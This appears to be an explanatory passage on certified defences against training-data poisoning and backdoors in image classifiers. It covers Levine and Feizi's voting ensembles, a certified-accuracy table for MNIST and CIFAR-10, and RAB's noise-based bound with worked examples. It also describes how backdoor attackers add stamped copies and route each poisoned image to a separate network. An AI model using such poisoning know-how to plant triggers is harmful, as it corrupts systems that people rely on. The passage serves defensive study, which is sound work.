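Suppose 250 networks vote, with 150 votes for "cat", 60 for "dog" and the rest spread over other classes. After 44 changes, "cat" still leads by at least 106 to 104. After 45, the two could tie at 105 each. Levine and Feizi break ties by class number, so the prediction is safe against 45 changes if the tie goes to "cat" and 44 if it goes to "dog".

The certificate counts each added or removed image as one change. Altering an existing image counts as two, because it removes the original and adds a new version, which may end up in a different part. The certificate therefore covers only 22 altered images, or 0.044% of the CIFAR-10 training set. An attacker who adds stamped copies and leaves the originals alone, as in BadNets, uses one change per copy.

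An attacker who knows the rule for dividing the data can adjust the pixels of each poisoned image so that each one goes to a different network. This doesn't weaken the certificate, because it is already calculated as if every change to the training data took a vote from the winning class.

### Certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the ensemble classifies correctly and whose certificate covers a given number of changes. The last column of the table shows the largest number of additions or removals for which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

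| Dataset | Networks | Average training images per network | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | not reached |

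The nine changes on CIFAR-10 correspond to four altered images. Even this small guarantee greatly reduces accuracy, to 70.16% for the vote compared with well over 90% for ordinary training. On MNIST, 509 changes correspond to 254 altered images, and accuracy is still above 93%.

The gap between the datasets arises because a network can learn more from a few MNIST images than from a few CIFAR-10 images. The networks trained on about 50 images each are 76.97% accurate on MNIST and 23.20% accurate on CIFAR-10. A defence of this kind tested only on MNIST would look far more practical than it is.

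The certificates also cover far fewer changes than known attacks make. The 150 altered images that Qi and colleagues used for a BadNets-style attack on CIFAR-10 count as 300 changes. Since k networks can tolerate at most k/2 changes, certifying a prediction against this attack would take at least 600 networks, each trained on about 83 images, and they would have to vote unanimously. The attack might still fail against the ensemble, but there is no proof that it would.

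Certified accuracy is also pessimistic because it allows for a different poisoned training set for each test image, whereas a real attacker has to choose one for all of them.

Much larger certificates are possible if the attacker can change only labels. For this case, Levine and Feizi let every network learn from all the images without labels, and divide only the labels among the networks. On CIFAR-10, half of the test images were certified against 392 changed labels, and accuracy was 89.02%. But this version does not cover backdoor attacks that add a trigger to the training images.

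These figures date from 2020. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method, but *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poison any defence can tolerate. If the conjecture is correct, both methods are already within a constant factor of that limit when they use the most data-efficient way of training, and much larger certificates would require networks that learn from fewer examples.

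### What a certificate says about a triggered image

The figures in the table are for ordinary test images, but a backdoor matters when the image carries a trigger. A certificate for a picture of a cat does not apply to the same picture with a white square added in the corner. The defender has to count the votes again for the altered picture.

A certificate shows that a limited amount of poison didn't change the ensemble's prediction, but the prediction can still be wrong. If the stamped cat gets 150 votes for "cat" and 60 for "airplane", up to 44 changes to the training data can't have altered the result, so an ensemble trained without the poison would also have answered "cat". With the votes reversed, the certificate is just as strong, and an ensemble trained on clean data would also have answered "airplane". The trigger may hide part of the cat or work as an adversarial example.

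*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) assumes a limit on the size of the trigger as well as on the number of poisoned images. The defender makes many copies of the training set, adds different random noise to every image in each copy, trains a network on each copy and combines their predictions by vote. If the noise is much stronger than the trigger, the networks can hardly learn from the trigger.

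Let δᵢ be the change that the attacker makes to training image i, and let ‖δᵢ‖ be its size, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The prediction for a triggered input is certified if

√(Σ ‖δᵢ‖²) < (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote, and p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If the attacker adds the same trigger δ to r images, the left side becomes √r × ‖δ‖, so the more images the attacker poisons, the fainter the trigger must be for the guarantee to hold.

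Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the shares are 90% and 10%. The right side is then about 1.28. Turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1, so the certificate covers this trigger in one training image. With two images, the left side is √2, or about 1.41, which exceeds 1.28, so the certificate no longer applies. The original BadNets attack on MNIST added thousands of stamped images.

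The certificate compares the poisoned training set with one that has the attacker's false labels but no triggers, so it shows only that the trigger had no effect. The false labels may still have done harm. The bound also applies only to the triggers in the training images. Weber and colleagues have a more general theorem for a method that adds noise to the test image too. If the trigger at test time is also small enough, the theorem can guarantee that the triggered image gets the same label as the original.

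In practice the certificates are small. According to Levine and Feizi, the largest one reported for a two-class version of MNIST, with 13,007 training images, was 2 pixels across the whole training set.
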